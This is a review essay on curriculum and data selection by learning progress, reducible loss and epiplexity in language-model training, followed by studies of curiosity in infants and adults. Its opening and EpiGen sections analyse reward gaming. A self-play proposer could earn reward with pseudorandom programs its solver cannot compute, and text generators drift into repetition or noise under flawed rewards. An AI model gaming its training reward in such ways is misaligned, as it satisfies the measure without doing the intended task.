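Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model both invent programming problems and solve them. For each problem it proposed, the model received a reward of 1 − p, where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, or nothing if all the attempts failed or all succeeded. The reward was therefore highest for problems the model rarely solved, and would be about 0.75 for the random four-option question.

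To guard against randomness, the system ran each proposed program twice and rejected it if the outputs differed. A program that prints one coin flip passes this test half the time. A deterministic program that scrambles its input, as a pseudorandom generator does, always passes. If such a program prints a single bit and the solver can't do the calculation, p stays near one half on new inputs, and the proposer keeps earning about 0.5.

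The method still worked well on the published tests. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained without problems written by people improved from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics and from 56.6% to 61.6% in programming. But that comparison is with the untrained model, so it does not isolate the effect of the proposer's reward. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which replacing the reward with one that peaked at p = 0.5 reduced final validation accuracy by 2%. *SPELL*, by contrast, reports steadier training with a bell-shaped reward centred on 0.5 than with the reward from *Absolute Zero*, which it describes as vulnerable to answers that are correct by luck. The best shape for the reward probably depends on the rest of the system.

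Problems with the same success rate can also teach different things. *CompassPlay* (2026) notes that training on candidate problems and measuring the improvement would reveal their value, but requires extra training and evaluation for each group. The method instead rewards the proposer when the gradient from a generated problem aligns with the gradient from reference problems. On a question with a random answer key, success is unrelated to the answer given, so the gradient and its alignment with any reference gradient both average zero. This removes the noise trap on average, but the learner needs a reference set that represents what it should learn.

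### Predicting progress across thousands of goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) selected goals by measured progress. Its agent, a small language model, acted in a text world where it could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, and only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal.

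Over 500,000 episodes, uniform sampling would try each goal only about 20 times, too few to measure its success rate reliably. A second copy of the language model therefore learned to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of the goal, so practice on one goal also updated the estimates for similar ones. Progress on a goal was the absolute difference between this copy's current prediction and that of an older version.

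This was the only method to reach 90% success on every kind of goal without expert help; uniform sampling and a method that tracked each goal separately did not. A version that used expert-defined groups learned faster. The experiment did not include p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, as a score for selecting goals. That score would also have avoided the impossible goals, since their success rate was zero. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for sharing information between goals than for using learning progress instead of success rate.

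### Stepping stones and random tries

If a learner gets no signal from a difficult task, such as Graves and colleagues' hardest repeat-copy task, it can practise *stepping stones*, easier tasks that build the skills it lacks.

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, so there is less than a 1% chance that any of eight attempts succeeds. If the trainer supplies the first nine steps, the success rate rises to 50%, where the learnability score is highest. Once the model gets the last step right 90% of the time, the trainer can hide another step, and the success rate is still 45%. *EvoCoT* (2025) uses this approach by having the model generate a chain of reasoning from a known answer, then train with progressively less of it.

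Someone has to supply the easier tasks or a way of generating them. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses a generator with adjustable settings and doesn't assume that anyone knows which settings are harder. It keeps a changing collection of useful levels, alters them to make new ones, and tries others at random. On the DICE task, it scored 71.8 after long training, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving. Tests with parts of the method removed indicated that most of this gain came from the altered levels.

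Random choices help when a task becomes learnable only after the learner has mastered something else. Gaven and colleagues' agent gradually reduced its share of random choices, but never below 20%. In one test, it had mastered picking up objects and growing plants, and measured progress was zero on every goal. It could then select the herbivore goals, which made up 0.7% of the total, only by choosing at random. With 20% of its choices random, it would try one of them about once in 700 episodes. The version with expert groups chose at random among five groups instead of thousands of goals, so at the same random share it would try a herbivore goal about once in 25 episodes. This version did find new sources of progress sooner.

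Random tries are much less effective on a problem like sparse parity, where the learner must train for a long time before the loss drops. If a parity task takes 50,000 training steps and the learner spends 1% of its steps on it, the loss will not drop until about step 5 million. Even that assumes that training on other tasks doesn't undo the small weight changes made by the parity training.

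## Does choosing text by progress or structure train better language models?

During *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text. No checker marks its answers, so a score for choosing text usually has to come from the loss. *OPUS* (2026) divides selection methods into static and dynamic ones. Static methods score the whole collection once, before training, and keep the highest-scoring text. Dynamic methods score new candidates at every step with the current model, so they can account for what it has already learned.

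Text also contains noise, such as phone numbers and tracking codes, which a rule that favours high loss will tend to pick.

### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, wanted to find the training examples that would most reduce a classifier's loss on held-out data. Training on each candidate to find out would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. For an ideal Bayesian learner, learning one example lowers the loss on the held-out set by exactly as much as learning the held-out set lowers the loss on that example. They therefore trained a reference model on the held-out set and gave each candidate the score

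score = current model's loss − reference model's loss

Suppose an image has the wrong label. The current model's loss on it might be 4 nats and the reference model's 3.9, so the score is only 0.1. An example the current model has mastered also scores close to zero, because its loss is low. If the current model's loss is 2 nats and the reference model's is 0.4, the score is 1.6, and the example is worth training on.

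The method, RHO-LOSS, scores ten random candidates for each one it trains on. The table gives final accuracy in per cent on two sets of small images, with correct labels and with 10% of the labels replaced at random.

| Rule for choosing examples | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, noisy labels | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest loss | 90 | 28 | 42 | 4 |
| Lowest reference loss | 60 | 62 | 43 | 43 |
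| Uniform sampling | 87 | 85 | 54 | 50 |
| RHO-LOSS | 91 | 91 | 61 | 60 |

Choosing examples with the highest loss did almost as well as RHO-LOSS on CIFAR-10 when the labels were correct, but far worse when they were noisy. Choosing examples with the lowest reference loss avoided the noise but kept picking ones the model had already learned. These large differences are the clearest evidence from ordinary supervised training that reducible loss is a better guide than raw loss.

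RHO-LOSS reduces computation less than it reduces training steps. On a million clothing photographs from the web, it needed on average 18 times fewer steps than uniform sampling, but scoring the candidates also takes computation. Counting both the scoring and the training of the reference model, one network needed 2.7 times less computation to reach the best accuracy of uniform sampling.

The reference model can be small and inaccurate, but it must not have trained on the examples it scores. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes this kind of score as better than raw uncertainty because it excludes unlearnable points, but the version it describes uses a reference model trained on the full training set. If that model has memorised a random string, its loss on the string is low, and subtracting that loss makes the string look learnable. When Mindermann and colleagues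 had no held-out data, they split the training set in two, trained a reference model on each half and used it to score the other half.

Their tests used labelled images, apart from two small language tasks. *Sequence Reducible Holdout Loss for Language Model Pretraining* (Thirukovalluru, Monath and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to pretraining, and *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applied it to single tokens. The latter's model, Rho-1, processes whole passages but trains only on the tokens whose loss most exceeds that of a reference model, which represents the kind of text Rho-1 is meant to learn. With 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, this raised accuracy on nine mathematics tests by up to 30 percentage points. With 80 billion tokens of general text, the average gain over 15 tests was 6.8%.

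These gains are much larger than those from the methods below that use no reference model. But a reference model trained on good mathematics also helps identify text that resembles good mathematics, so the gains can't all be credited to avoiding noise.

### One loss curve for each kind of text

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, do without a reference model. Their method, ADO, chooses among domains, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers, instead of single examples. During training it fits a power law to the model's loss on each domain:

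L(n) = ε + β n^(−α)

Here n is the number of training samples so far, and ε is the estimated irreducible loss. The slope of the curve gives the expected fall in loss from one more sample:

α × (L − ε) / n

ADO predicts learning progress from a smooth curve instead of measuring it on a single noisy step. The curve is a power law, so its slope is always proportional to the reducible loss, L − ε. Elsewhere, progress and reducible loss can differ, as on the long plateau of sparse parity. A domain whose loss stayed flat before a sudden fall would not fit the curve, and ADO would neglect it until the fall began.

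The irreducible loss of language, ε, is hard to estimate, but the method only needs the fitted curve to be accurate near the current point in training. If the estimate of ε is a little too high, a larger α can compensate and leave the slope nearly unchanged. Jiang and colleagues refit the curves throughout training. Their forecasts overestimated the final loss but were accurate over short periods.

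Loss on one domain may also fall because of training on another. ADO therefore multiplies each domain's slope by a credit score, which is the square root of the domain's recent share of the training data. It also multiplies the slope by the domain's natural share of the collection. It then averages the weights over the whole run and gives every domain at least 1% of the samples.

The ADO experiments used models with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on seven tests of language and reasoning.

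| Mixture of domains | 124M model | 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| ADO | 47.0 | 59.0 |
| In proportion to size | 46.3 | 58.5 |
| Online Data Mixing, which favours high loss | 46.1 | not tested |
| Equal weights | 45.7 | 55.7 |

ADO had the best average at both model sizes, but it beat sampling each data source in proportion to its size by only 0.7 points for the small model and 0.5 for the large one. The paper doesn't report how much these averages vary across repeated runs.

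The comparison with Online Data Mixing tests progress against prediction error on real text. The difference was 0.9 points, far smaller than the collapse with noisy image labels. One reason is that the Pile has no domain of pure noise, so a preference for high loss can't do the model much harm. The preference did have the predicted effect on code, which is more predictable than prose. The model trained with Online Data Mixing ended with a loss of 1.54 on code, against 1.40 with ADO.

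ADO adds only about 20 minutes to a training run of three and a half days. This matters because, as Jiang and colleagues note, Kaddour and others found that data selection often fails to beat ordinary training when both get the same computing budget. Jiang and colleagues also searched directly for a good order of the training examples for two very small networks, and the order they found clearly beat a random one across 50 repetitions. The search took far more computation than the training it improved, so the difficulty is in finding a good order with little computation.

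Finzi and colleagues later estimated epiplexity from the area under the loss curve. By this measure, models trained with ADO acquired more epiplexity than models trained on the natural mixture, although ADO was not designed to increase it.

### Choosing the domain that adds most structure

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026) turns that estimate into *EpiSelect*, a rule for choosing data during training. The rule uses the current loss in place of the final loss, which is unknown until training ends. For a single domain, the rule follows in three steps.

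1. The area so far is the sum, over all n tokens seen, of the loss when the model first saw the token minus the current loss.
2. If one more token lowers the current loss by δ, the gap grows by δ for every earlier token, so the area grows by nδ.
3. On a power-law curve, δ is α(L − ε)/n, so the area grows by α(L − ε).

The gain in epiplexity is therefore learning progress multiplied by the amount of data already seen. Suppose two domains both have an α of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 0.5 nats, but the model has seen one billion tokens of the first and four billion of the second. The loss on the first is falling four times as fast per token, so selecting by learning progress alone would favor the first domain. But the epiplexity gain is 0.15 nats for both.

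In practice the difference from ADO is smaller than this suggests, because ADO multiplies the slope by the domain's natural share. That cancels the division by n as long as the model samples domains in roughly those shares.

EpiSelect replaces ADO's credit score with a law that includes transfer between domains. The predicted loss on domain m is

L(m) = ε(m) + β(m) × [sum over k of γ(m,k) n(k)]^(−α(m))

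The number γ(m,k) is the weight that a token from domain k carries in learning domain m, and the weights for each m add up to 1. The gain from domain k is then the sum of its effects on all domains:

gain(k) = sum over m of α(m) × [L(m) − ε(m)] × n(m) γ(m,k) / [sum over i of γ(m,i) n(i)]

The method samples domain k with probability proportional to e^gain(k). It refits the curves every 1,000 steps, and each refit takes about 12 seconds. Most of the fitted weight was on each domain's own tokens. A few domains also strongly affected others, often in only one direction.

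Before testing the rule, Su and colleagues checked whether epiplexity predicts how useful a domain is. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the Pile's five largest domains. Estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' average accuracy on seven tests, while the length of the model's weight vector, which L2 gain is based on, had a correlation of 0.01.

With only five points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.99, by the usual approximation. Web pages came first on both measures, while scientific papers and code came last on both. The test questions were mostly in everyday English, so web pages might have come first simply because they resemble the tests.

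The Pile turned out to be a poor dataset for comparing selectors. Web pages make up 41% of the version that Su and colleagues used, and a method's score depended mainly on how many of those pages it chose. A model trained on the web pages alone beat ADO. ADO also gave web pages the largest share in its original experiments, so part of its advantage there may have come from that weighting.

They moved to the Common Pile, which has 30 domains, and limited the largest so that none could dominate. Every model trained on about 15 billion tokens. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on ten tests, with the standard deviation over three runs.

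| Model | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 38.7 ± 0.5 | 39.4 ± 0.2 | 39.5 ± 0.3 |
| 1.3B | 42.2 ± 0.2 | 42.8 ± 0.2 | 43.3 ± 0.1 |

At 124 million parameters, EpiSelect and ADO are level. At 1.3 billion, EpiSelect leads by half a point, which is more than the variation between runs, but much of that lead comes from BBQ, a test of social bias on which it scored 1.9 points more than ADO. The larger models all did worse on BBQ than the smaller ones, so it is a doubtful measure of general ability. Without BBQ, EpiSelect's lead over ADO falls to about 0.3 points, while its lead over training without selection stays at about 1.1.

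There is therefore fairly good evidence at this scale that EpiSelect beats no selection, but only weak evidence that it beats ADO. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring structure. With an α of 0.3, reducible losses of 1 and 0.5 nats give gains of 0.3 and 0.15, and the exponential rule then samples the first domain only 16% more often than the second. If typical gains are of this size, EpiSelect samples all the domains almost equally. The experiment did not include a mixture with equal weights, which would have shown whether evening out the domains was enough to produce the improvement.

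### Three rewards for a text generator

Choosing among existing domains is a mild test of a selection signal, because people wrote nearly all the text and none of the domains is pure noise. But a model that writes its own training data can produce unlimited noise if the reward favours it.

In the second part of their paper, Su and colleagues trained a generator to write text for a learner. Both started as copies of GPT-2, a language model with about 117 million parameters. Their method, *EpiGen*, repeats these steps 6,000 times.

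1. The generator writes a batch of 32 passages, each 512 tokens long.
2. The method adds this batch to 16 batches' worth of text drawn at random from everything the generator has written before, and measures the learner's average loss on all of it.
3. The learner takes ten training steps on the new batch only.
4. The method measures the loss on the same text again. The reward is the fall in loss.
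5. The generator becomes more likely to write such passages if the reward was above its recent average, and less likely if it was below.

EpiGen's reward is close to Schmidhuber's reward for compression, which also compares the old and new model on the same history, but EpiGen leaves out the length of the model. Training on a random string lowers the learner's loss on that string but should not lower its loss on the earlier text. Since the new batch is only one seventeenth of the text compared, the reward stays small.

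For comparison, they trained one generator to write text with low *perplexity* and another with a reward based on the current batch alone, and they kept a fourth frozen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss in nats. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 25 equally likely tokens. The results are averages over three runs.

| Source of the learner's extra training text | Perplexity of the text to GPT-2 | Repeated four-token sequences | Learner's perplexity on real web text | Learner's score on GLUE |
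|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 24.7 | 73.9 |
| Frozen generator | 63.1 | 1.6% | 26.6 | 76.0 |
| Reward for low perplexity | 5.8 | 46.8% | 32.9 | 75.9 |
| Reward from the current batch | 169.7 | 0.2% | 29.0 | 76.3 |
| Reward from all past batches (EpiGen) | 58.2 | 0.7% | 27.4 | 76.7 |

Real web text has a perplexity of 25.4 and repeats 3.4% of its four-token sequences. Rewarding the generator for low perplexity made it repeat itself, much as a robot rewarded for low error would keep its eyes closed. Rewarding it for immediate improvement, measured on the current batch, made its text increasingly close to noise. Only EpiGen's reward, which is for lasting improvement, avoided both problems. This experiment is the most direct test so far of these three rewards in language-model training.

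However, Su and colleagues give no formula for the current-batch reward, even in the appendix, and their descriptions of it differ. They first call it a learning-based reward that uses only the current batch, which sounds like prediction gain. Later they say that the generator trained directly on the learner's loss, which would be prediction error. Both signals are known to favour noise, so we can't tell from the experiment which one caused the problem.

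EpiGen also succeeded partly because its generator changed little. Its text had a perplexity of 58.2, close to the frozen generator's 63.1. The learner trained on the frozen generator's text predicted real web text slightly better than EpiGen's learner did, and both did worse than the original GPT-2. The reward kept the generator from going wrong, but by these measures it did not make the text more useful than the frozen generator's.

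After further training on the GLUE tasks, the learners' scores on them also differed little between rewards. EpiGen's learner scored 0.7 points higher than the frozen generator's and 0.4 higher than the one with the current-batch reward, differences that Su and colleagues describe as small compared with the variation between runs. Even training on the highly repetitive text raised the score two points above the original GPT-2's.

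Most of that shared improvement comes from one task, CoLA, in which the model judges whether sentences are grammatical. The original GPT-2 scored 26.1 on it, with a standard deviation of 9.5 over three runs, and EpiGen's learner scored 41.5. On the other six tasks, EpiGen's learner scored only 0.6 points higher on average.

EpiGen brought no improvement when both models started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, so it depends on what GPT-2 had already learned from real text. When the comparison in step 2 included real web text, the learner predicted web text better, and the improvement grew with the share of real text. The reward then measured progress on text that the learner was supposed to predict, much as target prediction gain does, and the generator had less opportunity to earn it by making its own output easier.

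### Programs that write practice data

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) trained small networks on strings of abstract symbols before training them on real text, and searched for the program that produced the most useful strings. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the programs. The programs' rules included nested brackets, sorting and cellular automata, and a filter rejected English words.

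Each search tried ten programs. The network trained on a program's output, and then a copy trained for up to 10,000 steps on the real task. If the result was no worse than the best so far, the search kept the program and the network. Otherwise it went back to the last accepted version. This selects programs by their measured usefulness, not by learning progress or epiplexity, so one can check afterwards whether selecting by epiplexity would have given the same programs.

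The search did find useful programs. For a network with 690,000 parameters, the perplexity per byte on Wikipedia articles was 5.28 after training on the final programs, 5.47 after a hand-written program and 5.60 without any synthetic data. But the programs helped mainly early in training on real data. Averaged over four datasets of stories, articles and code, their advantage over no synthetic data fell from 1.69 after 2,000 steps to 0.31 after 20,000.

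Gu and colleagues then estimated the epiplexity of each of 26 programs from the loss curve of a new network trained for one pass over 40,000 of the program's strings. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to give lower perplexity on Wikipedia, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The network's final loss on held-out strings had a rank correlation of only −0.08 with that perplexity, so knowing how unpredictable a program's output was would not have helped.

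| Source of the program | Epiplexity estimate | Final loss on the strings | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published generators | 843 | 0.859 | 5.69 |
| Hand-written | 1,115 | 0.986 | 5.47 |
| Random changes to the first program | 1,380 | 0.974 | 5.47 |
| First program of a search | 1,427 | 0.981 | 5.46 |
| Program kept after round 5 | 1,579 | 0.990 | 5.30 |
| Final program | 1,505 | 0.943 | 5.28 |

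The table leaves out 12 programs that the researchers had optimised for puzzles. Choosing the lowest final loss would have selected the published generators, which were the worst. But many of the 26 programs came from the same searches and shared most of their rules, so they are not independent observations. The programs with more epiplexity may also have been more varied, and the correlation can't separate the effects of the two.

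Epiplexity was less reliable for ranking programs within a single search. In all three Wikipedia searches, the final program had more epiplexity than the first, as it should. But in two of them, the program kept after round 5 had more epiplexity than the final program, even though the final programs gave lower perplexity on average. This is only weak evidence against the measure, because the difference in perplexity was about 0.01, while single runs varied by about 0.1. Still, a search has to choose between closely related programs at every round, and the experiment does not show that epiplexity could do that.

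The networks in this study were also thousands of times smaller than current language models. After 10,000 steps of training on real data, the advantage over using no synthetic data shrank from 1.25 for a network with 150,000 parameters to 0.27 for one with 690,000 and 0.20 for one with 3.4 million. With three runs at each size, none of these differences was statistically significant. The amount of synthetic data was fixed, so the larger networks received less of it per parameter, which may partly explain why the advantage shrank.

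## Do people and infants follow learning progress?

In 2007, Kaplan and Oudeyer proposed that the human brain also computes learning progress and uses it to decide what to pay attention to. This is harder to test in people than in robots, because psychologists can't measure a person's loss directly and have to infer it from what infants look at and what adults choose. Much of their evidence concerns a simpler pattern, which is that people tend to prefer things that are neither very easy nor very hard to predict.

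### Neither too simple nor too surprising

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, writing around 1960, explained curiosity as a conflict between possible responses. Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious U*, express the theory as a formula:

curiosity ∝ average strength of the responses × entropy of the responses

Suppose someone asks which planet is the hottest. A person who knows little might think of all eight planets, each with a strength of 0.05, so their curiosity is 0.05 × 3 bits of entropy = 0.15. A person who hesitates between Venus and Mercury, each with a strength of 0.8, has a curiosity of 0.8 × 1 bit = 0.8. An expert thinks only of Venus, so both entropy and curiosity are zero. Curiosity therefore rises and then falls as knowledge increases, forming an inverted U.

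In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) looked for the same pattern in 42 infants aged seven and eight months. On a screen, a box opened repeatedly and either did or didn't reveal a toy. The chance of a toy was fixed within each sequence but ranged from 0 to 100% between sequences. A sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second. The researchers predicted each outcome with the add-one rule that the tallying learner uses in the four-source example, and measured surprise by the log loss of that prediction.

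Infants were most likely to look away from reveals that were very predictable or very surprising, and least likely at about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to an outcome with a predicted probability of 42%. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), with a one-standard-deviation increase in the squared distance from average surprise making looking away 5% more likely. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, the effect was much stronger, at 43%, when the predictions took account of which object had appeared just before.

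Neither experiment tested whether infants avoid noise. Each toss of a fair coin has about 1 bit of surprise, which is close to the level infants preferred in the first experiment. An infant who simply liked that level would therefore keep watching coin tosses indefinitely.

### One curve, several explanations

*The Curious U* reviews seven theories that can produce an inverted U, including learning progress. Whether learning progress produces one depends on the learning curve.

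Suppose a learner's competence c at some task grows with practice time t as c = 1 − e^(−αt). Progress is then α(1 − c), which is highest for tasks the learner has never tried, so it doesn't follow an inverted U as competence grows. Two changes to these assumptions would produce an inverted U.

- The learner also cares how likely it is to meet the task again, and this chance is proportional to how often it has met the task before. The value of practice is then proportional to −log(1 − c) × (1 − c), which peaks at a competence of 63%.
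- The learning curve is S-shaped, so that learning starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Progress is then proportional to c(1 − c), which peaks at 50%.

The second expression has the same form as the learnability score for choosing practice problems, so it can describe either a learner that follows progress or one that simply prefers a success rate of one half. The two learners behave differently only when competence stays fixed at an intermediate level, as it does for someone guessing whether a screen will turn black or white.

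*On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information* (2023) reports an inverted U between people's curiosity about an answer and their confidence that they knew it, and this curve moved with the importance of the information. When people considered the information important, they were most curious at low to moderate confidence. This fits the idea that people weight learning progress by its usefulness, but a theory that doesn't involve learning progress could include the same weighting.

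Li and Gureckis (2019), in *Attention bias towards structure explained by an intrinsic reward for learning*, showed by simulation that learning progress can reproduce the infants' curve. They defined progress as the fall in the entropy of a learner's predictions after each item. They also simulated a 2013 finding by Zhao, Al-Aidroos and Turk-Browne that adults pay more attention to a screen location where items appear in fixed groups of three than to locations where the order is random. The simulated learner made more progress on the fixed groups than on the random items for almost the whole simulation.

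People's preference for structured streams is the closest human parallel to choosing structure over noise, but a preference for low loss would produce the same choice, as in the n-gram experiment. In a later experiment by Yu and Zhao, one of the two streams changed halfway through, so that both were then structured or both were random. People still favoured the location that had been structured at first. Li and Gureckis reproduced this with a slowly changing average of past progress, but a slow average of almost any reward would produce a similar preference.

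### Choosing among four families of monsters

A better test includes an activity on which people's success rate is middling and never improves. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, ran such a test online with 382 adults. Participants chose among four families of cartoon monsters and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature. In the third, the food depended on two features together, and in the fourth it was random.

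Everyone first practised 15 times with each family, then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 participants to learn as much as possible about all four families and that there would be a test at the end. The other 186 could do as they liked. The table shows how each group divided its choices, in per cent.

| Family | Asked to learn | No goal given |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
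| One feature, plus an irrelevant one | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features together | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

The people who were trying to learn spent more time on the impossible family than on any other. As a group, they behaved much like an agent that seeks high prediction error.

Ten and colleagues then fitted a model to each person's choices. The attractiveness of a family was

w₁ × success rate + w₂ × progress

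The success rate covered the last 15 guesses in that family. Progress was the absolute difference between the success rates in the first ten and the last nine of those guesses. The researchers compared models by AIC, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The average AIC was 492 for the model with both signals and 693 for random choice. The model with both signals also beat the single-signal models for 71% of the participants who were asked to learn and 74% of the others.

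This shows that progress helps to predict people's choices, but not that most people seek it. When the researchers rescaled each person's two weights to a common length, the average weight on success rate was −0.23 for people asked to learn and 0.26 for the rest, so those asked to learn tended to choose difficult families and the rest easy ones. The average weight on progress was only 0.06 and 0.08 respectively, with standard deviations of about 0.63, so many people must have had a negative weight and tended to leave a family when their results were changing. Including progress improves the fit for these people too.

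Among participants whose choices mainly followed progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low success rates. The progress-seekers also spent less time on the random family. However, cause and effect could run the other way, because only someone who begins to work out the two-feature rule has progress to follow there, whatever they were looking for.

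### Infants and information gain

Poli and colleagues designed a study in 2020 to separate surprise from learning in eight-month-olds. *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and extends it to a larger group. A shape appeared in the centre of a screen and then in one of four corners. In each sequence, the most likely corner had a probability of 60, 80 or 100%. The researchers calculated the information gain from each appearance in a corner as the divergence between the predicted probabilities of the four corners before and after it.

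The formula in *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* (2023) shows how this gain differs from surprise. The first time a shape appears, each corner has a probability of 25%, so the surprise is 2 bits. The probability of that corner then rises to 40% and each of the others falls to 20%, a gain of 0.08 bits. If the shape appears in that corner 14 times in a row and then in another, the surprise is 4.2 bits, but the gain is only 0.03 bits because one exception hardly changes the forecast.

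In the 2020 study, information gain best predicted where infants directed their attention. They tended to look away once they had little more to learn from a sequence. In the larger group, infants again looked longer when the gain was higher (p = 0.002), while surprise made no significant difference (p = 0.37). Unlike in the earlier analysis, they also looked longer at less predictable sequences. The larger group includes the original infants, so this is not an independent replication.

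The results are good evidence against surprise as the main signal, but weaker evidence for learning progress in particular. Information gain shrinks as observations accumulate, much as novelty does. The analysis controlled for the number of trials but did not test a measure of how fast the infants' own predictions were improving.

De Boer and colleagues also tested 60 of the children at age three and a half to see whether the infants who followed information gain most closely had higher IQs. The linear analysis they had planned found no relation. A more flexible curve explained 22% of the variation in IQ, but almost entirely because of the most sensitive third of the infants, so the finding needs replication.

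### Novelty as a rival

People may also choose something simply because they have seen little of it. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) compared novelty with progress in a game that 55 adults played. Three characters hid behind a hedge, and players guessed where each would reappear. One character's position was very noisy around a fairly stable average. Another's position had little noise, but its average often jumped. The third was intermediate in both respects. Players could switch characters at any time and received no reward for good guesses.

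Progress mattered most in players' decisions about when to leave a character. They were 12% less likely to switch when progress was one standard deviation higher, while novelty had no significant effect. Novelty mattered more in choosing the next character. One standard deviation of extra novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, though the effect of novelty faded during the game. Players liked the noisiest character least, and it was the only one on which their errors didn't fall.

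This study measured progress as the previous error minus the latest one. A lucky guess after an unlucky one therefore counted as progress, so some of the effect may reflect a tendency to stay after a success. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game and found that 102 four-year-olds also chose characters that offered more novelty and more progress. The children who gave more weight to progress learned better.

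The strongest recent challenge comes from a human version of the noisy TV. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked people to navigate a network of 61 pictures by clicking one of three disks below each picture. A path of six pictures led to a prize. From the fourth picture, one disk led to a region of 50 pictures, where two of the three disks always took people to another picture at random and the third took them back to the path.

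Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the path almost always led to the same one. An agent that seeks information gain should lose interest in the random region as it learns how the region works, but the 57 people in the analysis did not. Those whose path led to 2 francs searched for just as long in the last rounds as in the second. Some who had already found the 4-franc prize also kept visiting the random region, although there was nothing better to find. Most participants weren't lost, since 30 of them could later draw the whole path correctly.

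A model in which people seek rarely visited pictures reproduced this behaviour better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021) had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler network. But both studies asked people to search for a reward whose location they didn't know, which makes visiting new places sensible. *Novelty is not surprise* suggests that people asked to draw the most accurate map might seek uncertainty instead. The results therefore count strongly against the claim that progress generally protects people from noise, but less strongly against the claim that it guides them when their aim is to learn.

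### How could people measure their own progress?

A person who follows learning progress has to estimate it from a few noisy results. According to *The Curious U*, people therefore have to trade off short comparisons, which are noisy, against long ones, which are slow.

The monster experiment measured progress by comparing a person's success rates in the first ten and last nine of 15 guesses. On the random family, the two rates differ by 14 percentage points on average through chance alone. They would differ by about 20 points if the person's true success rate rose steadily from 50 to 100% over the 15 guesses, so a learner who relied on this measure would often mistake luck for progress.

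People don't seem to be very aware of their progress either. In 2014, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let adults choose among 64 games and asked them how much they had improved. What they chose next was related to difficulty and novelty, but not to their answers. Poli and colleagues respond that self-reports are imprecise and that people may track progress without being aware of it.

People might also rely on cues that usually accompany progress. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) describes work by Liquin and Lombrozo, who found that curiosity depends partly on whether a person expects to learn something by looking further. Metcalfe and colleagues argue that people become curious when they feel close to an answer. Berlyne's conflict could be another such cue, because several strong but competing answers suggest that the person knows enough to learn the right one. None of these cues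 requires a record of past performance, so they are hard to distinguish from progress in an experiment.

Researchers also disagree about whether a decline in performance attracts people as much as an improvement does. Chartouny and colleagues argue for using the absolute value of learning progress, partly because learners forget, and they also cite human evidence. In an experiment by Collins and Koechlin, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then slowly returned to 5%. In an arithmetic task, Sayalı and colleagues found that absolute progress explained both behaviour and pupil size better than signed progress did.

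The hedge game suggests that people follow signed progress instead. Their tendency to leave a character fell linearly as signed progress rose. If they had followed the absolute value, they would also have tended to stay when their errors suddenly grew. The tasks differ too much to settle the question, and Chartouny and colleagues call for experiments that compare the formulas on the same task.

### Mixtures of signals

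Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, returned to the monster experiment and analysed 159 participants who had no set goal. They considered four signals: the recent success rate, the variance of the right and wrong answers, and the absolute change in each. The variance is the same quantity as the learnability score, so the comparison tested that score as well as progress. They tried all 16 combinations of the signals and fitted how far back each person's memory went.

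Models with three or four signals generally explained choices better than those with fewer, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The model that most often fit best combined success rate with both kinds of change. In simulations, the best single-signal models could reproduce the choices of people who preferred the easiest family, but not those of the 30 best learners, who spent more time on harder families. Models with three signals could reproduce the best learners' choices.

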